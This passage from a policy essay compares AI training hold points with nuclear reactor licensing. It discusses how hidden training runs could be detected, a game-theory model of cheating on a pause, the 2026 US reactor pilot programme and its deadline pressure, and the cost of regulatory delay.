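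### Hidden training and the fear of losing

The largest training clusters are about as hard to hide as a reactor. At an illustrative 5 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule, the cluster in the worked restart would draw 800 MW, roughly what Shoreham was built to generate. But a developer could use a cluster a tenth of the size, which would draw 80 MW, as a large factory might. The first run would then take 145 days instead of 14. Even when outsiders find the building, they cannot tell from its electricity use whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

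*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from arms control, starting with the negotiations over a comprehensive nuclear test ban. In early 1963, the difference between the American and Soviet positions came down to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The two governments could not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal. Inspectors of an AI halt would face a similar task, because they would have to establish that nobody was secretly training a large model.

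An AI developer also loses more by waiting than a reactor operator does. Demand for electricity will remain after a ten-day hold, but an AI developer's customers may move to a rival. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma because both sides would be safer if they slowed down together, but each must assume that the other could cheat.

Repeated dealings can make cooperation stable, and the speed of detection matters a great deal. Suppose each of two rivals gains 3 in every period if both respect the hold points, and 1 if both race. A cheat gains 5 in each period until the other discovers it, after which both race. Let *δ* be the value each rival places on a gain in the next period relative to the same gain now. If discovery takes *k* periods, keeping the agreement is worthwhile when

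$$\delta^k \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

*δ* must be at least 0.5 if discovering cheating takes one period, and at least 0.79 if it takes three. Rivals who do not trust each other can therefore still cooperate if inspectors catch cheating quickly.

The calculation assumes that the game continues. A government that expects one winner to take everything has little reason to care about later periods, and Kluth quotes President Trump: "Whoever wins AI wins". Kluth thinks AI may be closer to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and a crash can kill both. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose limits negotiated between states and emphasise how much AI could add to a state's power.

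A national hold point is a more modest goal than an international one. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. One rule for every American developer would at least address OpenAI's complaint that it paused in September without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards. It would not remove the fear of a Chinese lead, and that fear could become a reason to rush the reviewers.

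### The reactor pilot programme and its July 4 deadline

According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, the AI incidents of 2026 are unlikely to sustain political support for lasting oversight by themselves, because they have not caused large-scale damage. Existing approval steps can also come under pressure, as they recently have with the US reactor pilot programme.

The target of three critical test reactors by July 4, 2026, the country's 250th anniversary, came from President Trump's Executive Order 14301 of 2025, which directed the Department of Energy (DOE) to approve them. Developers went through DOE's own safety authorisation instead of NRC licensing. POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) gives the results:

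| Reactor | Developer | First criticality | Site | DOE programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | June 4 | Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor pilot |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | June 18 | Utah San Rafael Energy Lab | Reactor pilot |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | June 30 | Idaho National Laboratory | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad |
| Aalo-X critical test reactor | Aalo Atomics | July 4, 12:20 a.m. | Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor pilot |

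DOE thus exceeded the target by one, counting Unity. The pilot programme itself produced its third critical reactor 20 minutes into the final day.

Ward 250 went through a recognisable series of approvals. Valar received approval for its preliminary safety analysis in February 2026 and for the final version on April 23. The reactor then went through DOE's Operational Readiness Review and became critical 56 days after the April approval. It was the first DOE-authorised reactor that a company had built and operated outside the national laboratories.

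All four reactors reached criticality at essentially zero power. The Department of Energy (2026) called Aalo's achievement a "zero-power fueled criticality demonstration", the same phrase it had used for Mark-0. Valar said in May that it was aiming for the harder goal of power operations by July 4. When it announced criticality on June 18, it said it had met the order's milestone and begun raising power.

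Ward 250's low power is a good argument for a quicker review. Its planned initial test power is 100 kilowatts of heat. By the 6.5% rule, decay heat just after shutdown from that level would be at most 6.5 kilowatts, about the output of three electric room heaters. Darlington 1 produces 270 times as much heat at its 1% hold point as Ward 250 would at full test power.

The Breakthrough Institute, a research group, supports nuclear power but objected to how DOE ran the programme. *Making DOE's Nuclear Reactor Pilot Program Work*, which the group wrote well before the July 4 deadline, criticises officials for setting that date before they had issued guidance, received applications or chosen participants. DOE promised to review major safety documents in 45 days, although many of its experienced staff had left and a hiring freeze prevented it from replacing them. The group warned of "extraordinary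 pressure" on the licensing office to grant approval. It proposed structured hold points in the readiness reviews, so that DOE staff could manage the risk in stages instead of making a single yes-or-no decision by the deadline.

The formal approval steps remained in place despite the deadline. It is less clear how independent the approvals were, because DOE had both to approve the reactors and to meet the president's target. Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced that his side had "surpassed that ask and delivered four!", an odd position for an agency that was also supposed to be ready to refuse approval. The four successful starts are some evidence that the reviews were adequate for zero power, but they don't show whether DOE would have held back an unready reactor on July 3.

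Days before the deadline, Breakthrough Journal accepted that officials had chosen the date partly for effect, but argued that it pushed some developers to finish in years what normally takes about a decade, and that they gained hardware and test data. Aalo plans to continue in stages, testing its sodium systems, then going to full power, and then generating electricity. Its commercial reactor will still need NRC authorisation. The Breakthrough Institute wants the NRC to question DOE's analyses rather than simply adopt them, so a second agency would check the work before a larger reactor starts.

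An AI law that set a date for the first restarted training run would create similar incentives. Developers would look for the easiest run that would satisfy the law, and reviewers would know which answer their superiors wanted.

### Whether nuclear regulation is needlessly slow

Many supporters of the pilot think ordinary licensing had become the larger problem. New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* (2026) attributes the industry's stagnation after the 1970s to public opinion, political pressure and increasingly strict regulation. It says the approval process became so complex and costly that companies could hardly complete it without going bankrupt. The Breakthrough Institute complains more narrowly that developers had no practical option between small laboratory experiments and the long, expensive licensing of a large demonstration plant.

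The cost of a delay depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose a plant costs $10 billion and its owner borrows at 7% a year. A year's delay after the owner has spent the first $200 million adds $14 million in interest. The same delay after construction adds $700 million, and a large plant would also lose about $500 million in electricity sales at the illustrative price used earlier. Seabrook and Shoreham were expensive partly because disputes over emergency planning continued after the plants were built. A ten-day hold on the finished plant would cost about $33 million in interest and lost sales, or 0.3% of the construction cost. Someone can therefore think American licensing is far too slow and still support hold points, especially since the French approvals accounted for so little of the delay at Flamanville 3.

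Construction problems, not just regulators, cause expensive stops. Breakthrough Journal says the builders of Vogtle 3 and 4 several times had to stop, solve a problem they had discovered during construction, and perhaps ask the regulator to approve the solution. A slow regulator can prolong such a stop, but the builders would have had to fix the problem anyway. The journal recommends finding these problems in a prototype, where they are cheaper to solve.

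An AI developer would lose more from each day of delay than a reactor's operator would. If an 800 MW cluster costs $30 billion and lasts five years, it loses about $16 million in value a day, more than ten times what a large reactor earns from electricity. But the developer can use its cluster to serve customers or run evaluations until the agency decides, whereas a reactor waiting at zero power has no other use.
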